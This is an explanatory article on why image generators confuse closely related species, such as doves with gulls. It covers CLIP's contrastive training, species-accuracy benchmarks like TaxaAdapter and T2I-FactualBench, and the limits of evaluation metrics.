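# How AI models associate concepts without clear categories, and why image generators confuse doves with other birds

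## What does it mean for an image generator to draw the wrong bird?

Text-to-image generators make pictures from a written description, called a prompt. They learn how words relate to pictures from very large collections of captioned images. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's models make more than 3 billion images a week. Most generated pictures look convincing, but they can still show the wrong thing. Someone who types "dove" may get a white bird with its wings spread against the sky, and notice only on a second look that it has the heavy hooked bill of a gull or the thin perching legs of a songbird.

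No published study appears to report how often image generators draw the wrong bird when the prompt is just "dove", so the dove serves here as an illustration. The general failure is better documented. In *TaxaAdapter*, Khurana, Karimi Monsefi and colleagues (2026) show FLUX.1-dev, an open-weights image model, producing lifelike pictures of the wrong species. They attribute this to such models learning coarse categories such as "bird" or "fish" more than individual species. This explanation is the premise of their own method, which gives a generator extra species information, so it merits further study but is not yet a measured result.

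硅星人's *10 亿 Token 开源万只假鸟， AI 伪科普正在「污染」下一代的常识* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese technology press, describes a developer who had an image model redraw all of the about 11,000 living bird species as stickers. Although the model was given photographs of the right species, it drew some legs and feet wrong in the developer's own trial runs. It gave hummingbirds, which have very short legs, the long legs of a sparrow. It also gave the peregrine falcon thin claws instead of powerful feet, because belly feathers and a branch had hidden the feet in the reference photograph, and the model had to fill the gap after a script cut the branch away. The commentary is a polemic against a single project and contains no controlled test.

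### Doves, pigeons and gulls

The dove is a tricky example because the word is used loosely. English speakers use "dove" and "pigeon" for members of one bird family, Columbidae, which has about 350 species. The smaller ones tend to be called doves and the larger ones pigeons, but usage is inconsistent and zoologists don't distinguish between the two. The rock dove, *Columba livia*, is the same species as the city pigeon, which descends from domesticated rock doves that escaped. The stock dove belongs to the same genus, most of whose members are called pigeons.

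A street pigeon is a defensible result for the prompt "dove" because pigeons and doves belong to the same family, though the user may have wanted the emblem of peace. A gull is wrong on any reading of the prompt, since gulls belong to a different family and order. Gulls resemble the popular image of a dove mostly in being white, which is poor evidence that a bird is a dove. Wild rock doves are pale grey with two black bars on each wing, and although some domestic breeds include white birds, many gulls, egrets and terns are also white.

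Shape is a better guide. Members of the pigeon family have stout bodies, small heads, rather short necks and slender bills. Some species also have a fleshy patch at the base of the bill. A *diagnostic trait* is a feature that distinguishes one kind from the kinds most like it. The diagnostic traits that separate a dove from a gull are easy to see once a viewer looks for them. Those that separate close relatives can be tiny. Khurana and colleagues mention slight differences in the curve of a beak, and species that differ only in faint markings on the head or throat.

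Whether the bird is wrong also depends on how specific the prompt was. A picture of a street pigeon is defensible for "dove" but plainly wrong for "mourning dove", which names a single American species.

### Association and category structure

An *association* is a learned tendency for a word and certain visual or verbal features to appear together. "Dove" is associated with white, spread wings, olive branches and open sky. Associations vary in strength, and a strong one doesn't rule out others. *Category structure* organises things into kinds. Bird is the *parent concept* of dove because it is the broader kind that includes doves. Dove and gull are *sibling concepts*, which are different kinds under the same parent. Each kind inherits its parent's properties, and sibling kinds exclude each other.

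Linguists call the parent a hypernym and the siblings cohyponyms. *Do I look like a "cat.n.01" to you?* (Moskvoretskii, Lobanova and colleagues, 2025) uses both terms in a WordNet-based test of image generators. WordNet is a database that arranges English words by "is a" relations, such as "a cappuccino is a coffee" and "a husky is a working dog." For the dove, association and category structure lead to different expectations.

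| | Association alone | Category structure |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | White, the colour that most often accompanies the word | Any colour that occurs among doves, grey and brown included |
| Bill | Probably slender, but open to the bills of other white birds | The slender bill of the pigeon family, whatever the scene |
| Family | None, only more or less closeness to "pigeon", "gull" or "peace" | Columbidae, with everything true of all its members |
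| Gulls | A bird halfway between dove and gull is possible | A gull is another kind, so no dove is a gull |

The columns are idealisations, and they will often agree. If the training captions link "dove" strongly enough to slender bills and small heads, a purely associative model draws a correct dove every time, so the picture doesn't reveal how the model organises its concepts. The columns differ when there are few training examples or when two kinds of bird share most of their features. In those cases, an associative model can draw a bird with a feature from a similar kind, which a rule of exclusion would prevent.

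Some recorded errors look very much like the result of association. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) tested DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI generator, with a prompt for a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site. The pictures contained both kinds of crane, the bird and the lifting machine, although the prompt never used the word. When the experimenters asked only for a bird and a construction site, the effect disappeared. Apparently the model associated the description with the word "crane", and the word with its other meaning. A system that sorted things by kind would not connect a wading bird to a machine. Even in 2022, the effect varied by model. A much smaller generator did not reproduce it, and Stable Diffusion, an openly available diffusion model, seemed to show it less often, partly because it often failed to follow the prompt at all.

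The word *titmouse*, the name of a small songbird, causes a similar problem. *Gradient-Free Classifier Guidance for Diffusion Model Sampling* (2024) reports that the prompt "tit mouse", spelled as two words, produced birds with mouse features. A sampling method meant to strengthen the effect of the prompt made the mouse features stronger as well as the bird features.

These two cases depend on words with a second meaning. A dove can come out as a gull without one, so crabs are a closer parallel. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate images of "rock crab" and "fiddler crab". Most of the images showed a crab, but the shapes and colours under each name seemed to vary too much for a single species. The model captured the general concept of a crab but blurred the differences between species. The researchers judged this by eye, without a panel of experts, and reported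 the same problem with many other animals and fungi.

Sometimes the generated bird matches no particular species. *AI-generated images and their impact on birding* discusses one such picture, of small birds on sunflower heads, made with the generator now included in Adobe's image editor, Photoshop. The birds have white wing-bars and a believable mixture of browns, greys and pinks, and they look enough like finches that a casual viewer could take the image for a photograph. "The wrong bird" can therefore mean a substitution (a gull where the user asked for a dove), a mixture (a dove's body with a gull's bill) or a generic bird that nobody could name.

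An AI tool can also substitute the wrong bird when a user only wants to sharpen a photograph. 硅星人's commentary recounts a case from a letter in *Nature Ecology & Evolution* in which a birdwatcher in Brazil used a Google AI tool to sharpen a blurry photograph, then uploaded the result to iNaturalist, a site where volunteers record wildlife. For a while, the record was accepted as a rare local sighting of a red-winged blackbird. Experts then checked the original photograph and found that it showed a common local relative, and that the tool had added the blackbird's plumage.

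Moskvoretskii and colleagues try to measure how much sibling concepts blur together. Their *specificity* score is a ratio whose denominator is the image's average similarity to the sibling concepts, so, other things equal, a dove that looks more like a gull scores lower. Instead of ordinary accuracy, they use a separate measure of the image's similarity to the requested concept, along with its similarity to the parent and sibling concepts, because it is difficult to call a picture of a concept entirely right or entirely wrong. That is reasonable for "landscape" but less so for a dove, whose bill a birdwatcher can check. All these scores, including specificity, are weaker when the siblings are close, because they rely on CLIP, a model that rates how well images and texts match. Khurana and colleagues describe CLIP as lacking the fine-grained understanding needed to tell closely related species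 apart. If so, the scores would tend to miss confusions between those species.

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion and FLUX are both *diffusion models*, generators that start from noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. A *text encoder* first converts the prompt into *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, a text or an image, and items that the model treats as similar get similar lists. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, which learned its embeddings through contrastive training, a procedure that pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Khurana and colleagues point out that the name of a species carries no information about its form. The word "dove" doesn't describe the bird's bill, so any information about the bill in the word's embedding has to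 come from training.

The generator then starts with random noise. A second network, the denoiser, estimates which part of the current image is noise, and the program removes some of it, then repeats the process. Khurana and colleagues ran 50 steps for each image. The denoiser uses the embedding at every step, through connections that let different regions of the image respond to different parts of the prompt. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, and a last component expands the result into the finished image.

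When an image generator draws a dove with a gull's bill, the error could arise at more than one stage. The embedding of "dove" may be so close to those of other white birds that it doesn't specify which bill to draw. Or the embedding may be adequate, but the denoiser may still draw the bill most common on white birds in flight. The basic process doesn't include a final step that checks the bird against a list of traits.

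Many products rewrite the prompt before it reaches the encoder. When Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* tested DALL·E 3 in the spring of 2024 with "generate a banana", the system first expanded the prompt into a paragraph about vibrant yellow colour, natural curve and glossy texture. Expanding "dove" this way might help by adding a small head and a slender bill, but it might equally add only more words for white.

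This outline fits Stable Diffusion closely but fits some of the most heavily used current systems less well. In the system card addendum for GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI (2025) contrasted DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the newer generator, an autoregressive model inside ChatGPT. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, as a language model produces text. The newsletter Interconnects guessed that GPT-4o drafts an image this way and then uses a diffusion model to finish it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to say whether its later Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid, and the September 2026 announcement of Images 2.5 gives no architecture either. Google's public description is also brief. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes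 a multimodal model, one that handles text, images, audio and video together, built on Gemini 3 Flash.

These systems may also gather information before drawing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that adds reasoning and live web search to image generation. In principle, such a system could look up what a dove's bill looks like before drawing it. Results from Stable Diffusion therefore help explain how a generator can draw the wrong bird, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens in the products most people now use.

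### Miscounts, misplaced colours and cartoons

A picture can also differ from its prompt without showing the wrong kind of thing. If someone asks for three doves and gets four, the generator has made a counting error, though every bird may be a perfect dove. Drawing the wrong number of body parts is a similar error. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) retested a set of awkward requests, including one for a rabbit with four ears. In November 2024, ChatGPT had failed on 11 of them after three tries each. By July 2025, it failed on only four of those 11, along with one new problem, and it drew the rabbit correctly.

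An image generator can also give an attribute to the wrong object. A prompt for a white dove beside a brown owl may produce a brown dove and a white owl, with both birds otherwise correct. *UniGenBench++* (2025), a broad test of image generators, scores this kind of skill under "feature matching", separately from quantity, style and world knowledge. A model can be good at one of these skills and poor at another. HiDream-v2L, one of the weaker models in the comparison, scored about 90 out of 100 on world knowledge, 66 on quantity and 45 on feature matching. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored above 90 on all three. None of the categories tests whether a model can distinguish closely related species, so even Nano Banana Pro's scores don't show whether it can draw a dove rather than a similar bird.

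A stylised bird departs from real anatomy in ways the user wants. A dove in a logo may have no feet, and a cartoon dove may have eyelashes. Khurana and colleagues' method takes the species through one channel and leaves pose, background and style to the ordinary text prompt, so a user can ask for a schematic sketch of a given species that keeps its traits. A simplified dove with a slender bill is still a dove, but a hooked bill and webbed feet are errors even in a sketch.

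## How often do image generators draw the wrong kind of thing?

When a prompt names a particular species, open-weights generators released between 2022 and 2024 usually draw a different one. In March 2026, Khurana and colleagues published tests of three such generators alongside their own method, TaxaAdapter. On a set of 156 species, the most accurate of the three drew the right one in fewer than 3 images out of 100. On a different set of 500 species, it was right about 12 times in 100, or 21 times when the prompt used common names instead of Latin ones. Generators make far fewer of these errors when the prompt uses a broad name like "dog".

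### Tests on named species

The 156 species come from a subset of iNaturalist photographs covering 10,000 species of plants, animals and fungi. Khurana and colleagues took their evaluation protocol from *TaxaDiffusion* (2025), an earlier training method by several of the same researchers. *TaxaDiffusion* measured image quality and similarity to the species name, but not how often a generator drew the right species. The 500 species come from TreeOfLife-1M, a collection of a million images covering more than 200,000 species.

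*Species accuracy* is the share of generated images that a classifier assigns to the requested species. Khurana and colleagues built the classifier by adding a simple final layer to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to turn its output into species names. They trained this layer on about 500,000 real photographs, separate from those used to train TaxaAdapter. They also report a top-5 score, which counts an image as correct if the requested species is among the classifier's top five predictions.

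| Generator | 156 species, top-1 | 156 species, top-5 | 500 species, top-1 | 500 species, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.09% | 2.69% | 9.32% | 25.54% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large | 2.12% | 7.05% | 11.00% | 29.32% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2.82% | 6.60% | 12.44% | 31.14% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large, fine-tuned | 4.10% | 13.33% | 20.46% | 50.36% |
| FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuned | 2.92% | 8.08% | 13.06% | 34.70% |
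| TaxaAdapter (built on Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 59.81% | 83.78% | 61.98% | 82.96% |

The percentages are consistent with ten images per species, or 1,560 images in the smaller test. If so, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 17 of them correctly and FLUX.1-dev drew 44. The fine-tuned versions were trained further on species photographs using LoRA, a low-compute technique that trains small added components and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

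The classifier named the right species in 72.26% of real iNaturalist photographs, so it probably rejected some correct generated images, and even a perfect generator might score well below 100%. But errors on that scale can't explain scores of 1% to 3%.

TaxaAdapter and the classifier both learned from iNaturalist photographs, which may explain part of TaxaAdapter's large lead. Its images may match the classifier's training photographs in framing and lighting as well as in anatomy. However, fine-tuning should have given Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large much of the same advantage, and it still reached only 4.10% on the 156 species. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from better information about the species.

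The wording of the prompts is a more serious problem. Khurana and colleagues gave the generators each species' full scientific classification. For Brewer's sparrow, a small North American bird, this was seven Latin names, from kingdom to species. Few users would type that, and a generator that fails with the Latin names might still draw a decent Brewer's sparrow from the English one.

In an appendix test of FLUX.1-dev on the 500 species, common names raised species accuracy from 12.44% to 21.28% and the top-5 score from 31.14% to 42.42%. The headline figures therefore understate how well the model works for an ordinary user, although it still missed the species nearly four times out of five. The appendix has no such comparison for the two Stable Diffusion models or for the 156 species. Even if common names doubled FLUX.1-dev's score on the 156 species, the model would be right less than 6%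 of the time.

The same model scored more than four times as high on one set of species as on the other, which is a reason not to treat either figure as a general error rate. The classifier's photographs also came from different collections.

Neither figure is specific to birds. For birds alone, Khurana and colleagues report image quality and a similarity score from BioCLIP, a CLIP relative trained on species photographs and their taxonomic names. On 51 bird species, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 12.19, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large 10.66 and FLUX.1-dev 9.61. TaxaAdapter scored 20.19 without training on any of those species, but it takes its species information from BioCLIP, which may inflate its score. These scores can't be converted into an error rate, but they provide no evidence that the newer models were better at birds.

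### Specific and general names

To compare specific names with general ones, Huang, He and colleagues (2024), in *T2I-FactualBench*, took 100 prompts that each combined several specific things and replaced the specific names with general ones, such as "dog" for "Basset hound dog". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, compared each thing in the picture with a reference image and gave one point each for shape, colour, texture and distinctive details.

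With general names such as "dog" instead of specific ones such as "Basset hound", FLUX.1-dev's score rose from 55.3 to 84.3 out of 100, and Stable Diffusion 3.5's rose from 65.0 to 85.3. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 went from 34.8 to 46.9. FLUX.1-dev was about 37 points ahead of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on general names, but only about 20 points on specific ones.

Indirect evidence also suggests that Stable Diffusion gets many ordinary kinds right. *Fake it till you make it* trained image classifiers entirely on pictures from Stable Diffusion, then tested them on real photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. With 1,000 kinds of object and animal to choose from, the classifier's top five guesses included the right answer 70.3% of the time. With 100 kinds, the figure was 91.7%. A classifier could hardly score this well if most of its training pictures showed the wrong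 thing. Stable Diffusion did get some kinds wrong. For example, it drew butterflies for "papillon", a dog breed, because *papillon* is French for butterfly.

Huang and colleagues' full benchmark covers 1,600 specific concepts, including animals, plants, foods, landmarks and famous people. They chose names with fewer than four narrower kinds beneath them in BabelNet, a large database of words and concepts. The simplest prompts just ask for an image of the named thing. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI generator from 2023, scored highest at 55.5. Its score leaves out people, because OpenAI's policy restricts pictures of individuals. The others scored as follows:

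| Generator | Score on single concepts |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 46.2 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.8 |
| Playground v2.5 | 45.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 40.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 35.6 |
| PixArt-alpha | 26.4 |

The judge gives partial credit, so a score of 46 doesn't mean that 46% of the images show the right thing. A gull drawn for a dove could earn the points for colour and texture but not those for shape and details. Many of the names include the parent concept, as in "Keeshond dog", so a generator that ignores the first word will still draw a dog. GPT-4o's scores agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (rank correlation 0.57), but the older automatic measures did worse, at 0.35 or below.

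Familiar names raise the scores considerably. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 46.2 on single concepts but 68.9 on prompts that combined several, which ought to be harder. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their use of a language model to generate sensible combinations. These tended to include well-known things, such as Taylor Swift with a Shiba Inu instead of a flying lemur. If the researchers are right, the choice of names alone can change a model's score by 20 points or more.

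The models did relatively well on animals, artefacts and food, and poorly on plants and places. Huang and colleagues suspect that common training datasets contain too few plants and places, but they did not test this. The models often left statues and architectural decoration off landmarks, and made mapo tofu, a Sichuan dish, look too smooth.

Asked for a Baird's tapir, a large Central American mammal, a model drew a wild boar, an error much like drawing a gull instead of a dove. Tapirs and boars both have heavy bodies and long snouts, but they are not closely related. Another prompt, for an Egyptian Mau cat and a Basset hound, produced animals with each other's traits.

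Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe a more general pattern in their WordNet benchmark, which covers 11 image generators and an image search. For the most specific concepts in the taxonomy, the generators tended to draw the broader concept without the features that distinguish the specific one. The rock crabs and fiddler crabs described earlier fit this pattern, since Stable Diffusion usually drew a crab but not clearly the right one. Kandinsky 3 sometimes drew monsters for rare animal names. The researchers found these problems by looking through the pictures and don't give a count, so the pattern is plausible but its frequency is unknown.

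### Why image-quality scores miss these errors

A generator can score well on the usual measures of image quality while drawing the wrong species. One of the most common measures, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real images, and a lower score is better. In Khurana and colleagues' test on 156 species, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 66.91, Stable Diffusion 3.5-Large had 70.98 and FLUX.1-dev had 86.33. Ranking the models by FID gives the opposite order to ranking them by species accuracy, both in this test and on the 500 species.

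Khurana and colleagues also devised a measure to assess anatomy. One model describes the visible traits in each generated image without being given the species, and a language model combines the descriptions into a summary for each species. They summarize real photographs the same way, then calculate how similar the two summaries are.

On one version of this score, which uses the language model Mistral-7B to compare the summaries, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 0.88, FLUX.1-dev got 0.91 and TaxaAdapter got 0.93. Their species accuracies were 1.09%, 2.82% and 59.81%, respectively. TaxaAdapter therefore drew the right species about twenty times as often as FLUX.1-dev but scored only 0.02 higher. BERTScore, another way of comparing the texts, separated the models more clearly, with 0.28 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.34 for FLUX.1-dev and 0.41 for TaxaAdapter.

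The narrow range is probably because closely related species share most of their traits. A description of a small brown bird with a streaked back and a short bill fits many kinds of sparrow. In a small user study, 12 people, including two biologists, rated the summaries 4.25 out of 5 on average for correctness and completeness. These ratings are evidence that the summaries describe the birds well, but an accurate description of one sparrow may also fit its closest relatives.

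### Measuring whether a model knows what belongs to a kind

Species accuracy tests one name at a time. In *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023) tried to measure how well a generator's pictures follow the "is a" relations in WordNet. They generated 32 images for each broad concept, using prompts such as "An image of a dog", and ran them through a classifier that recognises the 1,000 kinds in the standard version of ImageNet.

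Their *in-subtree probability* measures whether a picture shows something that belongs under the requested concept:

$$\text{ISP}(s) = \frac{\sum_{x \in X_s} P(A(s) \mid x)}{|X_s|}$$

Here *s* is the concept, *X*<sub>s</sub> is the set of images generated for it, and *A(s)* is the set of ImageNet kinds that fall under it. *P(A(s) | x)* is the total probability that the classifier gives to those kinds for image *x*, and the score is the average of this probability over all the images. For example, if a generator makes two pictures for "bird", and the classifier gives all kinds of bird a total probability of 0.9 for one picture and 0.5 for the other, the score for "bird" is 0.7 out of a possible 1.

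A generator could score well on "dog" by drawing the same Labrador every time, so the second measure, the *subtree coverage score*, rewards variety:

$$SCS(s) = \frac{1}{|X_s|} \sum_{x \in X_s} D_{KL}\big(p_s(y \mid x)\,\|\,\hat{p}_s(y)\big)$$

In this formula, *p*<sub>s</sub>*(y | x)* is the classifier's probability distribution over the kinds under *s* for one image, and *p̂*<sub>s</sub>*(y)* is the average of that distribution over all the images. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. If every image shows the same breed, or the same blend of breeds, each image's distribution matches the average and the score is 0. If half the images clearly show one breed and the other half another, the score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. To summarise a whole model, Baryshnikov and Ryabinin average each measure over the concepts and divide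 by its maximum.

The test covered five generators from 2021 and 2022. An open version of unCLIP, the design behind DALL-E 2, was the most likely to stay within the requested kind, with an in-subtree probability of 0.352. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.329, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 0.297, and two earlier models, GLIDE and Latent Diffusion, scored about 0.22. But unCLIP was also one of the least varied, ranking fourth on coverage with 0.194. Stable Diffusion 1.4 ranked first with 0.256.

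The classifier recognises only 1,000 kinds and may spread its probability over several of them, so an in-subtree probability of 0.35 doesn't mean that 65% of the images were wrong. Some sensible pictures got low scores, including those for "optical device". Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored from 0.277 to 0.349 depending on the classifier, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

The lowest-scoring words included "oscine", a technical term for a songbird. Generators trained on many pictures of songbirds may still fail on this word, just as FLUX.1-dev did worse with Latin names than with common ones. A low score can therefore mean the model hasn't learned the word, even if it can draw the thing. Other low scores came from words with two meanings, such as "convertible" and "landing".

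The method has a bigger limitation for the dove question. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin prompt only with broader concepts, such as "bird", and not with the specific ImageNet kinds they include, such as "goldfinch". They accept any recognisable bird for "bird" and never check whether "goldfinch" produces a goldfinch.

In-subtree probability agreed with people's judgements better than CLIP similarity did. For 20 concepts, crowdworkers chose which of two images better matched the caption. In three comparisons between models, the rank correlation between their choices and the differences in in-subtree probability was 0.41, 0.63 and 0.63. For CLIP similarity it was −0.63, −0.10 and 0.59, so in the first comparison CLIP tended to favour the images that people rejected.

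This matters for the specificity score of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, which depends on CLIP. Their main text and appendix give different formulas for it, but the published scores fit the one in the appendix:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{similarity of the image to the requested concept}}{\text{average similarity of the image to its sibling concepts}}$$

A picture of a dove should score above 1 if CLIP rates it as closer to "dove" than to the other birds on the same level. The averages for all 12 systems lie between 1.16 and 1.23. The image search, which retrieved pictures from Wikimedia Commons, had the lowest average. Its pictures aren't a clean comparison because some were poor matches, but it is still odd that they scored below those of every generator.

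The specificity ranking also differs from human preference. Four annotators with a background in computational linguistics compared pictures in pairs, and their choices determined each system's rating. On 483 everyday concepts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 tied for first place on specificity, at 1.24, but had the lowest human rating when the prompts included dictionary definitions. It scored 900, against 1,056 for the most popular system. FLUX came last on specificity, at 1.14, but its human rating of 1,050 was among the highest.

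Two explanations seem possible. People may prefer an attractive picture even when it is less specific, which would make their preferences a poor guide to whether the picture shows the right bird. Or the score may favour Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its text encoder comes from CLIP, the same model used to calculate the similarities. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The two measures can agree, since Playground v2 tied for first on specificity and came second in the human ratings. Annotators no longer ranked Stable Diffusion 1.5 last when the prompts had no definitions.

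### Commercial generators and newer models

DALL-E 3 is the only commercial generator in these tests. None of the tests includes ChatGPT Images 2.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image or Nano Banana Pro, so they don't show how often the products people use in late 2026 draw the wrong species. But in 2024, DALL-E 3 beat the six open-weights models on specific concepts by at least 9 points, which suggests that commercial generators may do better than the figures for open-weights models indicate.

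General progress in image generation is weak evidence of progress with species. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score how well each model combined several things in one picture, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 15.1 while the newer FLUX.1-dev got 63.8. On single specific concepts, however, FLUX.1-dev scored about 5 points lower than Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Khurana and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1-dev was more accurate, but only by 2 to 3 percentage points.

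ChatGPT's improvement at drawing unusual body parts between November 2024 and July 2025, described earlier, is more encouraging, but those prompts state the feature to draw, such as four ears on a rabbit. The prompt "mourning dove" doesn't describe the bird's bill, tail or wing markings, so a model could become much better at following descriptions without learning what a mourning dove looks like.

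## How does a prompt word get tied to a visual concept?

An image generator learns from examples what a dove looks like, and both its text encoder and its denoiser contribute. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. Many later generators add or substitute an encoder trained only on text. Both kinds of training can produce similar representations for "dove" and "gull", though for different reasons.

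### Contrastive training in CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first tried a model that predicted the exact words of each caption. A simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contained, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as fast. For CLIP, they replaced word prediction with matching whole captions to images because this made learning another four times as efficient.

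Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs. One encoder turns every image into an embedding, and a second encoder does the same for every caption. The program scales the embeddings to the same length and calculates the *cosine similarity* of every image with every caption. This is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program then multiplies the similarities by a scale factor, which training can raise to at most 100, and a function called softmax turns the results for each image into probabilities that add up to 1. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is low when the true caption gets most of the probability. For image *i*, the loss is:

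$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s\,(x_i \cdot y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s\,(x_i \cdot y_j)}}$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of the image, *y*<sub>i</sub> is the embedding of its own caption, *y*<sub>j</sub> is the embedding of any caption in the batch, *N* is the number of pairs and *s* is the scale factor. CLIP also compares each caption with all the images and averages the two losses.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top gives an equivalent form:

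$$\ell_i = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-s\,(x_i \cdot y_i \,-\, x_i \cdot y_j)}\Big)$$

The loss depends only on how much more similar the image is to its true caption than to each of the other captions in the batch. No term in it measures whether the encoder represents the bird's bill.

### A dove and a gull in the same batch

Some invented numbers show how this works for siblings. Suppose a photograph of a dove has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of about 32,000 unrelated captions, and the scale factor is at its maximum of 100. Each unrelated caption adds *e*<sup>−20</sup> to the sum, so all 32,000 together add about 0.00007. The loss is therefore almost zero, so the encoder learns very little more from this image.

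One additional caption about a gull, with a similarity of 0.28, adds *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.135. This raises the loss to about 0.13 and lowers the true caption's probability from nearly 100% to 88%. The gull caption contributes about 2,000 times as much to the loss as all the unrelated captions combined.

Lowering the gull caption's similarity from 0.28 to 0.25 removes most of this loss, bringing it below 0.01, and training then has little further effect on the gap. The gull caption is still much closer to the dove photograph than the unrelated captions are. Contrastive training can therefore reach a low loss while leaving siblings such as doves and gulls close together.

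For training to push a dove photograph and a gull caption apart, the two also have to be in the same batch. If one caption in 100,000 names a gull, and the program fills batches at random, a batch of 32,768 has about a 28% chance of containing at least one. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP for 32 passes through the data, so a given dove photograph would share a batch with a gull caption in about nine of them. For a species named in only one caption in 10 million, the chance is about 0.3% per batch, and roughly nine in ten photographs of its closest relative would never share a batch with a caption naming it. Training therefore has very few chances to separate rare species from their relatives.

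Even when the gull caption is present, the encoder can use any difference that distinguishes the two birds' photographs. If most gull photographs show the sea and most dove photographs show rooftops, it can tell them apart by the background without using the bill. This can be good enough for matching captions, but it doesn't help with drawing the bird.

CLIP's training still teaches it to distinguish many kinds well. Radford and colleagues report that it matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that trained the classifier. But the training does much less to separate two kinds that look alike when one of them rarely appears in the training data.

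### Word order in early encoders

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 test cases, to test what else an encoder might fail to learn. In the relations part, a model chose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the attributes part, the captions swapped the attributes of two objects, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on attributes, compared with 50% for guessing.

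A third part gave the model the correct caption and four scrambled versions of it, so guessing would score 20%. CLIP chose the correct caption for 46% of images from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and 59% of images from Flickr30k, a similar collection. CLIP was therefore somewhat sensitive to word order, but it often chose a scrambled caption over the correct one.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then scrambled the word order of every caption in the COCO test set and tested whether CLIP could match each of 5,000 images to the right caption. CLIP ranked the right caption first for 34.1% of the images, down from 50.3% with the captions intact. The researchers call losses like this marginal, but a drop of about a third seems larger than that. Still, a model that relied on grammar would have done far worse with captions like "eating the grass horse the".

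Their explanation is that a random training batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the encoder can match captions to images without using word order. To test this, they trained CLIP further on batches made deliberately harder. They added captions with swapped words and, for each image, one of the three most similar images in the dataset.

| Test | CLIP | CLIP after training with difficult alternatives |
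|---|---|---|
| Relations | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 59% | 91% |

The additional training used COCO images, which may have helped on the COCO test, but the gain on Flickr30k was almost as large. CLIP's architecture could evidently represent word order, but the original batches did little to encourage this. Adding swapped captions is much like putting a gull in every batch that contains a dove, although the researchers didn't test closely related species.

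### The colour of lemons

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, found a different failure that involves association more directly. They made 494 images, each showing photographs of two fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background, and tested whether CLIP could identify the colour of one of them. They used CLIP to compare each image with five sentences such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple", each naming a different colour, and took the best match as the model's answer.

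When an image contained one object, CLIP identified its colour correctly 92.9% of the time. With two objects, its accuracy fell to 1.1%, far below the 20% expected from guessing, and it gave the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. For example, it matched an image of a lemon and an eggplant to a purple lemon.

Yamada and colleagues call this *concept association bias*. The word "lemon" already covers both the lemon and its yellow colour, because the two are so closely associated. It doesn't cover the eggplant, but "purple" partly does, because purple is associated with eggplants. "Purple lemon" therefore matches more of the image than "yellow lemon" does.

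They checked this explanation using fruits and vegetables in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon with a green eggplant, so that the usual associations didn't apply. CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time. It still hadn't connected each colour to its object, but the usual associations no longer biased it towards the wrong colour.

The bias varied with the way a model had learned to connect images and text:

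| Model | Right colour | Other object's colour |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| BLIP, contrastive component | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| BLIP, captioning component | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| BLIP-2 with a language model | 60.4% | 37.7% |
| OFA | 85.5% | 7.8% |

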